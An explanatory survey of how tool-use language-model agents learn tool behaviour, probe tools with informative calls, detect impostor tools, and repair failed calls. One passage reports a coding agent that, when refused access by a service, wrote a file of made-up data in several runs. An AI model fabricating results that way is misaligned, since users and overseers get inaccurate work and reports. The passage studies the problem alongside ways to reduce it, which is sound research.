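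In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) studied agents that make several attempts at the same task. They found that the best form of memory depends on how the agent searches for a solution. Reflections on earlier attempts raised accuracy in all seven comparisons, but the gain was statistically significant in only two, both with a method that searches a tree of possible actions. Extracted facts, such as the location of a file, did not raise accuracy, but they shortened the agent's work by 19–26% on tasks where the same facts were useful again.

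### Values that no longer apply

The sandbox's response for `create_order` also contains an order number, say 88120. An agent that copies it into `get_order` during a real task will get an error or, worse, someone else's order. LTP's warning is meant to prevent this. Mao and colleagues tested whether LTP's benefit depends on the specific identifiers in the bank by renaming them all. On 200 file-system tasks, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance, so the agent was apparently learning the structure of the responses. The test covered only identifiers, and a bank would still become outdated if a tool's behaviour changed.

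Longer records carry a greater risk. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents, one agent received a complete trajectory from another kind of task and made errors by copying commands that did not fit its own task. More abstract advice transferred better.

*Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 2,391 tasks. Each task kept the general procedure of an earlier one but changed details such as people, files or dates. The software retrieved one past trajectory for each task and gave it to the agent either in full or as a short note. The note listed the steps to reuse, the values to look up again, when the old procedure applied and a final check. Agents succeeded on 51.6% of tasks with the full trajectory and 62.3% with the note, which also reduced token use by almost half.

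This result is consistent with LTP's, because three short excerpts contain far fewer irrelevant values than a complete trajectory. The notes also had an advantage over summaries written in advance, because the model had already seen the new task and could judge which details still mattered. An agent could likewise store raw tool responses and write a new note from them for each task. This would preserve details that an early summary might drop, but it would require an extra model call that LTP avoids.

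## Choosing trial calls that reveal how a tool behaves

An agent can record only what its calls reveal. A trial call is useful if the tool's response would differ depending on how the tool works. Expected information gain measures how much a call is expected to reveal, so an agent can compare calls before making them.

### Expected information gain

An invented tool, `get_temperature`, returns a city's average temperature on a past date such as "05/05/2026". Its documentation doesn't specify whether the day or the month comes first, or whether the result is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The agent therefore has four hypotheses, which it considers equally likely.

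Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single certain one has 0. The expected information gain of a call x is the entropy now minus the average entropy that will remain after the response:

EIG(x) = H(now) − Σ P(y | x) · H(after y)

The sum runs over the possible responses y, and P(y | x) is the probability that call x returns y. The table shows roughly what the tool would return for Madrid under each hypothesis.

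| Date in the call | Day first, Celsius | Day first, Fahrenheit | Month first, Celsius | Month first, Fahrenheit | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05/05 | 17 | 63 | 17 | 63 | 1 bit |
| 13/03 | 11 | 52 | Error | Error | 1.5 bits |
| 01/07 | 26 | 79 | 6 | 43 | 2 bits |

The date 05/05 is 5 May in either order, so the response doesn't show whether the tool reads the day or the month first. It does show that the temperature is in Celsius, because 17 °F would be far too cold for Madrid in May.

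A call with the date 13/03 reveals the order of the day and month whether it succeeds or fails. If the day comes first, the tool returns the temperature for 13 March. If the month comes first, it returns an error, because there is no thirteenth month. A success also reveals the unit, but an error leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the expected gain is 2 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 1.5 bits.

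The best of the three calls is 01/07, which would return a different number under each hypothesis. The call works only because the agent knows that Madrid is much warmer on 1 July than on 7 January. In Singapore, where the two months are about equally warm, it would be no better than 05/05.

The calculation covers only the hypotheses on the agent's list. Some date parsers read the month first but swap the numbers if the first is above 12. A tool with such a parser would accept 13/03, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the day always comes first. The call with 01/07 would avoid this mistake.

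### Queries chosen by information gain

Nobody can list every way a real tool might behave, but a language model can suggest likely ones. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, built a search on this idea for black-box functions, whose code the learner cannot read:

1. A language model writes many programs that fit the known inputs and outputs.
2. The software groups programs that give the same outputs on a fixed sample of inputs. Each group is a hypothesis, with a probability based on how likely the model was to write its programs.
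3. The software queries the function with the input that has the highest expected information gain, and discards every program that predicted a different output.
4. The search stops when one group has more than half of the probability.

If the right group starts with probability p, no higher than ½, and every answer is certain to provide at least b bits, the search needs at most

⌊(1/b) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

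queries. For p = 1/1000 and b = 1, that is nine. The result is correct as long as no wrong group started with a higher probability. The proof assumes exact probabilities, which the software can only estimate from a sample of programs.

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, with the names removed and a budget of 30 input–output examples. For comparison, they had the language model choose its own inputs and stop when it was confident. With ten examples supplied at the start, the search raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 29.9% to 41.5% and Olmo3-7B's from 11.3% to 33.2%. Accuracy rose for five of the six models but fell from 26.4% to 22.6% for Ministral-8B. All six are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

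The informative queries mainly reduced the number of calls needed. Each guaranteed 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for random or deliberately varied inputs, and the search finished in fewer rounds. But random or varied inputs gave the same search about the same final accuracy, so much of the improvement over the unaided model probably came from considering many programs at once and discarding those that failed.

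Overconfidence was a larger obstacle. For every model, the most probable group was correct far less often than its probability implied, so the search often stopped early with a wrong program.

Overconfidence also distorts the choice of probes. If the agent is 95% sure that the weather tool puts the month first, the expected gain from 13/03 drops from 1.5 bits to 0.34, because the agent already expects an error. The expected gain from 05/05 is still 1 bit, so the agent would choose 05/05, which cannot show whether it is wrong about the date order.

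Other recent systems divide the work similarly. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to propose hypotheses in simulated science experiments and selects the experiments by information gain. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a shopping assistant that selected its questions by information gain was more likely to find the product a customer preferred.

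### Tests that only confirm a guess

Without such a procedure, people and language models often test a guess with cases they expect to fit it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. Many assumed something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any increasing sequence, so these triples always fitted and didn't expose the mistake.

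Six participants got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 eventually found it. Those who were right the first time had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models 80 games of this kind with various rules. A model had 45 turns per game, and on each turn it stated a guess and tested a triple. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B, run without the thinking mode that generates reasoning before the answer, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that tested more triples that contradicted their guess tended to find more rules.

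Two instructions first developed for people further improved some models' results. The first was to make the next triple the opposite of the last in some respect. The second was to find two complementary rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. Across both instructions, the average success of the six models with a thinking mode rose from 42% to 56%. For the five models without one, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction but fell to 13% with the second.

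Better tests only partly explain why models succeed. When the researchers turned on thinking mode in three Qwen3 models, the models succeeded more often even though they made proportionally fewer contradicting tests.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories of words instead of numbers. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden category was "animal", and it had 20 turns to find the category. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, finding the category in 75% of 100 games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. GPT-5-Nano found it in 12%.

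GPT-5.2-Chat expected only 27% of its tests to fit its guess, compared with 66–82% for models without extended reasoning. Across all 12 models, those with a higher share of such tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). This could partly be because more capable models are better at everything, so the prompt experiments by Jhaveri and colleagues are stronger evidence that the choice of tests matters.

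Confirming tests are not always useless. Bertolazzi and colleagues build on work by the psychologists Klayman and Ha, who showed that the right kind of test depends on how the guess is wrong. The same holds for an agent's beliefs about which inputs a tool accepts:

- **The belief is too narrow.** The agent thinks `create_order` accepts at most 40 items, but the limit is 100. Orders of 10, 20 and 40 will all succeed. Only an order above 40, which the agent expects to fail, can correct it.
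- **The belief is too broad.** The agent thinks the tool accepts any delivery date, but it accepts only future ones. A past date, which the agent expects to succeed, reveals the mistake.

An agent rarely knows which of these mistakes it has made, so it needs tests on both sides of the supposed limit.

Models that failed also tended to consider irrelevant patterns. In 92% of its failed games, GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter. An agent would make a similar mistake if it attributed a tool's error to the length of a customer's name.

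### Games with no stated rules

In Wason's task, the player knows that there is a rule to find and how to test it. But in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small visual games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent gets no instructions and no stated goal. Each game is played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to work out from the results what each action does and how to complete a level.

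The score for a level, as *Memento 3* (2026) defines it, is

min{1.15, (h/a)²}

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. An agent that takes 40 actions where the baseline took 20 therefore scores 25%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so an agent can think as long as it likes about which experiment to try next.

Humans can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, beating the previous record of 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and created its own shorthand to track the state.

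Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves, while a provider's own adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning. The table combines results from ARC Prize with standard scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
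| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6. The two settings retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. An agent that loses track of what it has ruled out may have to test the same ideas again.

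An agent can also keep this memory in ordinary files. Frieder (2026) built an agent on an open-weight model in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The agent tests each hypothesis with a short batch of actions, then records confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in separate files. It scored 75.56 on the public competition leaderboard, but that score also depended on many other design and training choices.

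GPT-6 Astra performed better when it reasoned more before each action. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 38.6% at medium effort. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer actions.

The best current models are therefore excellent experimenters in these games. Cheaper models, which a company might prefer for routine work, do poorly, with ARC Prize listing Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. Some of the difficulty may come from vision rather than experimentation. When *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the games to text, humans no longer took fewer steps than the models.

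Experimenting is also easier in the games than in tool use. The player knows from the start that it must explore, and completing a level confirms that it has understood enough. An agent with plausible documentation for a tool often has neither advantage.

### Stopping at the first plausible result

With real tools, agents can also end their search too soon. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to find a customer's video-game purchase without knowing which database contained it. An agent using MCP-Zero, an existing method, opened a collection named "Purchase History", found a record with the category "Accessories", and concluded that it could not identify the game. The information was in another collection of the same database, "Customers".

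The team's method, BRIA, investigates each candidate in a separate branch and shows the agent the results side by side. The agent then keeps only the useful branches, so failed attempts don't clutter its context. On 75 tasks with real MCP servers, BRIA raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 75.4% to 89.8%, but GPT-6 Luna's only from 60.5% to 62.4%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of branching, because BRIA also searches for tools differently.

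### Telling apart tools with identical descriptions

BRIA's candidates at least had different names and descriptions. A malicious or careless developer can publish a tool with exactly the same description as a trusted one but different behaviour. The provider of a trusted tool can also replace it with an altered version. ProbeID, by Chen and colleagues, identifies the right tool by its responses:

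1. When someone first approves a tool, ProbeID generates a bank of valid probes from its schema and records the responses.
2. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly draws m probes from the bank and sends them to every candidate.
3. It scores how far each response differs from the record, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in the team's census of MCP servers.
4. It selects the candidate with the lowest average distance. If even that candidate is too far from the record, or two candidates are too close to each other, it declines to choose.

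If the trusted tool is among the candidates, the nearest one is correct with probability at least 1 − δ when

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n+k)/δ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- n is the number of tools in the registry and k is the number of impostors, so there are at most n + k candidates.
- δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong choice.
- γ is the margin, the smallest amount by which a wrong tool's average distance from the record exceeds the right tool's.

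For 10 candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(400) ≈ 5.99. A margin of γ = 0.5 requires 8 × 5.99, or 48 probes. A margin of 0.2 requires 50 × 5.99, or 300. The number of candidates matters much less. With 1,000 of them and γ = 0.5, 85 probes per candidate would be enough.

The bound allows for tools whose responses vary at random, so a consistent tool can need far fewer probes. If an altered tool gives a different answer to 20% of inputs, the chance that m random probes all miss the change is about 0.8ᵐ, which is 4.4% for 14 probes. In a test with live tools, the detection rate followed this pattern.

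### ProbeID's results

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on 450 cases built from stored API responses, each with one genuine tool and eight impostors. ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases. Methods that compared only descriptions were right about one time in nine, as expected by chance. Checking whether responses were exactly equal matched ProbeID's score, so the benefit came from comparing behaviour rather than from the particular distance measure.

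The team then replaced trusted tools with altered versions, so there was no genuine tool to choose. With the equality check, ProbeID accepted 15.4% of the replacements after 8 probes, 0.6% after 32 and none after 64. These figures cover the eight altered tools for which at least one stored probe could reveal the change. ProbeID never rejected an unaltered tool.

Small changes were harder to catch. In a separate study, changes that affected one input in twenty went undetected on 14 of 22 local tools, even with the full bank. The team improved detection by tightening the thresholds, but it did so after seeing these results.

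Finally, an agent worked on 16 tasks with tools from four servers. Without ProbeID, the altered tools returned wrong values in 93 of 1,476 calls, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, they returned wrong values in 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting 9 tasks, and ProbeID blocked another 102 calls. Every task was rated a success in both conditions, so the benchmark's usual score would not have revealed the wrong values.

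A full ProbeID check can take 512 calls and several minutes on a slow tool. If a legitimate update changes a tool's answers, ProbeID also rejects the update until someone records new responses.

### Probes that cannot reach the difference

All the remaining wrong values came from the two altered tools that passed every stored probe. One works with tensors (arrays of numbers) created by earlier calls. Its stored probes referred to a tensor that none of them had created, so they did not trigger the altered behaviour. The other processes items in batches, and its schema allowed only seven distinct probes, none of which triggered the change.

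The original and altered versions of each tool return the same response to every stored probe, just as the date 05/05 reads the same whether the day or the month comes first. The margin γ on these probes is therefore zero for both tools, and the bound on m offers no guarantee for any number of probes. The expected information gain is also zero, so even 500 such calls provide no evidence of whether the tool has changed.

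More probes help only if some of them can expose the difference. For the tensor tool, a useful probe would have to create a tensor and then query it. L* tests sequences of calls to find differences of this kind, whereas ProbeID's bound assumes that each probe is independent of the others.

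## Repairing a failed call from its error message

ProbeID tests a tool before the agent uses it. Without such a check, an agent may discover a change only when a call fails during a task. The agent then has to repair the call using whatever information the error contains.

### The repair loop

Suppose the shop has renamed `user_id` to `customer_id`, and an agent with the old schema tries to place customer 4471's order:

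1. **Error.** `create_order` fails, and the agent's software adds the error to the model's context.
2. **Diagnosis.** The model decides whether the fault lies in the call, the server or its own permissions.
3. **Change.** It corrects an argument or picks another tool. If the fault seems temporary, it leaves the call as it is.
4. **Retry.** The next call either succeeds or returns another error to learn from.
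5. **Stop.** If no repair seems possible, or the agent has used up its attempts, it reports the problem to the user.

The number of rounds depends largely on how much detail the error message contains.

| Error message | What the agent learns | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| "400 Bad Request" | Something in the request is wrong | Which of the four arguments is at fault, and whether the problem is its name, type or value |
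| "unknown argument user_id" | The server does not accept this name | Whether the argument has a new name, such as `customer_id` or `account_id`, or no longer exists |
| "user_id was replaced by customer_id" | The new name | Whether 4471 is still the right value |

After the bare 400, the agent's schema doesn't help, because the call matches it. The documentation doesn't specify a date format, so the agent might suspect the date first and waste several calls trying other formats. The second message points to the right argument, `user_id`. If the agent then drops `user_id`, the server may return "customer_id is required", so even a failed repair can reveal the new name.

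Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, compared similar levels of detail in feedback across 50 small text games. A model had four attempts to write a plan of up to four commands, and a program rejected any invalid plan.

| Feedback on an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own error message | 28% of games won | 16% |
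| The location and the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same information in JSON | 72% | 58% |

Listing valid alternatives in the error message accounted for most of the difference, and the message's format had little effect. More attempts did not make up for missing information. With the original error message, Qwen won four games in a subset of 15, whether it had four attempts or eight. Both models are small, and a stronger one might guess a valid command more often.

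### When to retry, change the call or stop

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by the action they require. The agent should repeat the same call after a transient error, change the arguments after a fixable one, and report to the user after an unrecoverable one. After an ambiguous error, such as a missing file, it may need to try another path, use another tool or report to the user.

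A web API's HTTP status code gives a first indication of the source of an error. Codes from 400 to 499 mean the server reports a problem with the request, and codes from 500 to 599 mean the server itself failed. The table mostly follows the recovery guide in *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025).

| Response | Usual meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 400 or 422 | Malformed request or invalid content | Correct the arguments |
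| 401 | Missing or invalid credentials | Log in again if a tool allows it, otherwise stop |
| 403 | No permission | Usually stop and report |
| 404 | Nothing exists at this address | Check the address and identifier, then try another tool |
| 429 | Too many requests | Wait, then repeat the same call |
| 500 | Unexpected server error | Retry a few times with growing pauses, then stop |
| 503 | Overload or maintenance | Wait as long as the `Retry-After` header specifies, then retry |
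| Timeout | No response arrived in time | Retry if a second execution would do no harm |

A timeout does not show whether the server carried out the call, so repeating `create_order` could place two orders.

HTTP status codes are too general to show that a parameter was renamed. Problem Details for HTTP APIs, a standard published in 2023, adds a machine-readable problem type and a human-readable explanation. The shop could define a type for renamed parameters and add a field with the new name, so that software could repair the call without a language model.

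MCP tools generally give software less machine-readable information about a failure. The result of a failed call carries the flag `isError: true` and usually explains the error in prose. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, induced 21 failures on ten servers. In 18 cases, machine-readable fields showed that the call had failed, and in eight they indicated a broad response, but they never identified the specific cause or a repair.

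Software can try to classify an error message by checking it for known phrases. Woo and colleagues did this on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures. Their rules selected the right advice for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. The rules still raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion.

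### Advice that an agent cannot follow

A detailed message can also do harm. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, across 168 scenarios and seven types of failure. The experiment replayed BFCL tasks up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and continued from the same point with different error messages. The agents could call only the task's tools and had no terminal or clock.

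When the agent had made a mistake in its own call, such as a missing field or a wrong unit, the error message made little difference, and average recovery stayed within four points of the result for "Operation failed." These agents could find the mistake by rereading their call. The finding probably does not extend to renamed parameters, because a call that uses the old name, such as `user_id`, looks correct to an agent with an outdated schema.

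The wording mattered much more when the cause of the failure was outside the call. The table shows how often the agents completed the turn, averaged over the five models.

| Error message | Expired credentials | Rate limit | Missing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| The cause alone | 82% | 5% | 0% |
| The cause and a step the agent cannot carry out | 45% | 8% | 0% |
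| The cause and general advice, such as "Wait before retrying." | 84% | 6% | 28% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 88% | 53% |

The error message for expired credentials included a step the agent could not carry out, a terminal command copied from a real server. This step lowered GPT-5.5's recovery rate from 76% to 58% and GPT-6 Astra's from 75% to 6%. Astra had a login tool and had used the necessary credentials earlier in the conversation, but it usually left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally.

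The rate-limit results understate how well the agents did. The repeated call always succeeded immediately, so agents that retried without knowing the cause of the error did well. A real server might keep rejecting calls until the limit resets, and an agent that cannot wait would then be right to stop.

Xu and Wu also examined 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 included a next step, and half of those steps were right only under conditions the server could not observe. For credential errors, 62 of 67 steps required a terminal, a configuration change or a web page.

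The best remedy is for the server's developers to name one of the server's own tools in the error message. An agent's developers can instead delete misleading advice before the agent reads it. When GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, deleted the advice, following a short prompt, average recovery from the misleading credential message rose from 45% to 82%. Deleting advice would be a mistake for rate limits and missing permissions, because agents rarely recovered from those errors when the message gave only the cause.

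### Recovery after injected errors

Vuddanti and colleagues trained models specifically to recover from errors. PALADIN works in four steps:

1. A program injects failures such as timeouts, malformed responses and permission errors into tool-use tasks.
2. GPT-5 writes a continuation of each failed trajectory, with a retry, a corrected call, another tool or an explanation to the user.
3. The team fine-tunes a model on about 50,000 trajectories, of which 80% contain failures.
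4. In use, software matches each new error to the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and supplies the corresponding recovery action.

With Gemma-3-12B, an untrained agent recovered from 23.75% of failed calls, while a trained agent with stored examples recovered from a reported 89.86% (89.68% in the paper's results table). Without the stored examples, the trained agent recovered from 61.4%, so over two fifths of the gain came from looking up the right response.

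These results are hard to compare with real use because GPT-5 wrote the training repairs, simulated the tools and graded the results. The training may partly have taught models to produce repairs that GPT-5 rates highly. The team also reports a test on unseen errors, but nearly all the figures are identical to those from the main test, so they are weak evidence that the method generalises.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents without special training on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. At the fault level tested, about one call in six failed or returned altered data. The faults included timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, outdated data and schema drift. The study compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion agents, which also write a reflection after a failure.

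ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). A difference this size could easily be chance, though Gupta concludes from it that simpler agents are more robust. Agents completed 93.75% of tasks when rate limits were the only fault and 98.75% when timeouts were. Some rate-limited agents gave up instead of retrying. Gupta did not test schema drift on its own, so the benchmark provides no recovery rate for changed tools. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are well behind current ones.

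*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, mostly open ones with up to 32 billion parameters, on 199 tasks in which the first call always failed. The errors included a message that a tool parameter was no longer valid. Accuracy fell by roughly 30% across six kinds of error. But every error was temporary by design, so the test rewarded retrying the same call even where a real change would require a different one.

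The renamed parameter in Kraishan's experiment also caused only one rejection, after which calls worked normally. Agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run in 59.2% of trials, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. The rejection still added 1.85 steps on average, more than any other fault. When a tool disappeared, agreement fell to 39.9%. The tools altered by Chen, Zhang and colleagues are closer to a real rename because their old versions stay deprecated.

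### Repeated calls and premature stops

Agents sometimes keep calling a tool after a call to it fails. In Kraishan's experiment, they called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5–22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault. Most of these calls had different arguments, which can be a reasonable way to search for the right ones. Agents sent three or more identical calls in only 0.8–1.8% of trials.

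Exact repetition is a bigger problem for very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters were to choose a particular wrong call from four candidates. The probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 when the call and its error were added to the context. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the increase, because language models tend to copy what is in their context.

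The models' tendency to copy the failed call explains why telling them not to repeat it did not help. Deleting the failed attempt was even worse, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the copying effect. The models tested are far smaller than those in most agents, and the effect weakened as model size increased.

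Larger models may instead retry too rarely. Woo and colleagues found that five of six open models with 7–35 billion parameters repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although a retry was the right response. When the software removed the failed exchange and put a note about the error in the user's message, these five almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors.

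But with this change, Llama-3.1-8B no longer stopped after errors it could not fix. Adding the instruction "Do not call any tool again." had no effect in 60 trials. The model stopped in 59 of 60 trials when the software instead kept the failed exchange and added the note as a new user message. Putting the note in a user message is a security risk, however, because it gives text from a tool the authority of a user's request.

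An agent that keeps going after it is refused access can end up inventing results. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. Without the note, Qwen3-32B wrote a file of made-up data in three of the six runs. With the note, neither Qwen3-32B nor the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote such a file, and both reported the refusal every time.

### Repairs that change the request

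A repaired call can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. For example, if the model rewrites the whole `create_order` call to correct the customer's identifier, it might also change the quantity from 2 to 1. The new call is valid, but the customer gets one box of paper instead of two.

A targeted patch reduces this risk by changing only the faulty part. JSON Patch, a standard format for such edits, can express the repair as one operation that moves the value from `/user_id` to `/customer_id` and leaves the item, quantity and date unchanged.

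*ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared patching a failed call with regenerating it in full. Every method received the failed call, the schema, the error's type and location, and the history of earlier repairs. Semantic success means that the repaired call did what the task required.

| Method | Semantic success | Tokens generated | Unrelated edits per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full regeneration | 91.5% | 137 | 0.188 |
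| Regeneration restricted to valid output | 88.8% | 146 | 0.174 |
| Patches from a fine-tuned model | 90.8% | 45 | 0.049 |
| ContractRL | 93.6% | 34 | 0.017 |

ContractRL also produces patches, but it blocks prohibited edits, can decline to repair a call, and uses reinforcement learning to reward repairs that achieve the task. The ordinary patches were slightly less successful than full regeneration, so the patch format alone does not explain ContractRL's higher success. The format more clearly shortens output and reduces unrelated edits.

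In a separate comparison, restricting the output to valid calls gave the highest share of valid repairs, 99.0%, but the lowest semantic success, 86.6%. Passing validation is therefore a poor measure of whether a repair preserved the user's request.

Patches suit errors in one or two fields, and ContractRL's success rate fell to 85.2% on calls with nested data and lists. All of these methods also need an up-to-date schema, because a check against the shop's old schema would reject `customer_id`.

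## Training models to cope with changed tools

A clear error message helps only if the model acts on it. Fine-tuning on tools that never change can make the model less likely to do so, because almost every call in the training data succeeds. Some teams have therefore trained models on tools that change or fail. PALADIN used injected errors, and an earlier method, ToolEVO, used outdated documentation. Chen and colleagues, who created `UpdateTool`, presented ToolEVO at ICLR in 2025.

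### How ToolEVO gathers trajectories

During training, the prompt contains the old documentation P_c while the server runs altered tools P_s. For example, the prompt describes a tool `LoadDB` with the parameter `DBName`, but the server accepts only `InitializeDatabase` with the parameter `DatabaseName`.

A program then explores many ways to answer each training question. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Each node of the tree is a situation, made up of the question, the documentation and all calls and responses so far. Each branch is one possible next step. The program repeats four operations:

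1. **Selection.** It starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest score at each node until it reaches a node without branches.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes five next steps and the program carries them out. If the last call failed, the model reflects on the cause and proposes corrections. Once a new tool has worked, the model can also record it with `UpdateTool`.
3. **Simulation.** The model continues from one of the new nodes until it gives a final answer. The program stores these steps so that it can reuse them later.
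4. **Backpropagation.** The program uses the reward (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one) to update the value of every step on the path.

Some earlier search methods stopped or backtracked when a call failed. ToolEVO continues from the error, and as a result many of its successful trajectories contain a failure and a recovery.

The team built 20 trees per question and kept up to four successful trajectories, which gave 27,823 for Llama3-8B and 32,034 for Qwen2-7B. Each model was its own teacher, with no stronger model to supply corrections. Fine-tuning then minimised

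L = −log π_θ(y⁺ | D, P_c)

where π_θ is the model's probability, y⁺ is a successful trajectory and D is the question. The condition includes P_c, the old documentation, so the model learns to produce a recovery even when its prompt is wrong.

### The selection formula

The score of a branch is

PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- s is the current node and a is a possible next step.
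- Q(s, a) is the average reward of the runs that took this step.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the model itself assigns to the step.
- N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken the step.
- c sets the weight of exploration. The team used 1.25.

The first term favours steps that have worked. The second favours steps that the model considers likely but the search has rarely tried.

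Suppose the invented shop has rejected an order with `user_id`. The model assigns probability 0.7 to repeating the call and 0.1 to sending `customer_id` instead. The search has visited this node nine times and repeated the call eight times. Two of those runs eventually succeeded and six failed, so Q = −0.5. Repeating the call again scores −0.5 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/9 = −0.21. If an untried step starts with Q = 0, `customer_id` scores 1.25 × 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.375. The search therefore tries `customer_id` despite its low probability. If that run succeeds, it can become a training example.

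### Results on ToolQA-D

To test ToolEVO, Chen and colleagues built ToolQA-D from an existing set of questions about flights, coffee prices, research papers and other data. They used GPT-4 to make two altered sets of the tools, changing their names, parameters and response formats. ToolEVO used one set for training, and the other appeared only in the test. The prompt always contained the original documentation.

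For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on trajectories gathered with the same kind of search but from unchanged tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on easy and hard questions. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

| Model | Unchanged tools (easy / hard) | Tools altered for training (easy / hard) | Alterations not used in training (easy / hard) |
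|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no fine-tuning | 35.5 / 14.9 | 31.5 / 9.8 | 10.7 / 8.0 |
| Llama3-8B, static tools | 70.2 / 29.5 | 37.2 / 13.0 | 20.4 / 9.0 |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 / 30.3 | 66.2 / 28.9 | 61.6 / 28.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, static tools | 68.8 / 30.8 | 40.8 / 17.3 | 47.8 / 16.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 / 31.5 | 68.7 / 32.1 | 65.3 / 27.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no fine-tuning | 65.2 / 45.3 | 63.5 / 35.0 | 60.2 / 32.1 |

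When the tools changed, Llama3-8B lost most of the benefit of static fine-tuning, though it still did better than with no fine-tuning. ToolEVO kept nearly all of the benefit, with little or no loss of performance on unchanged tools.

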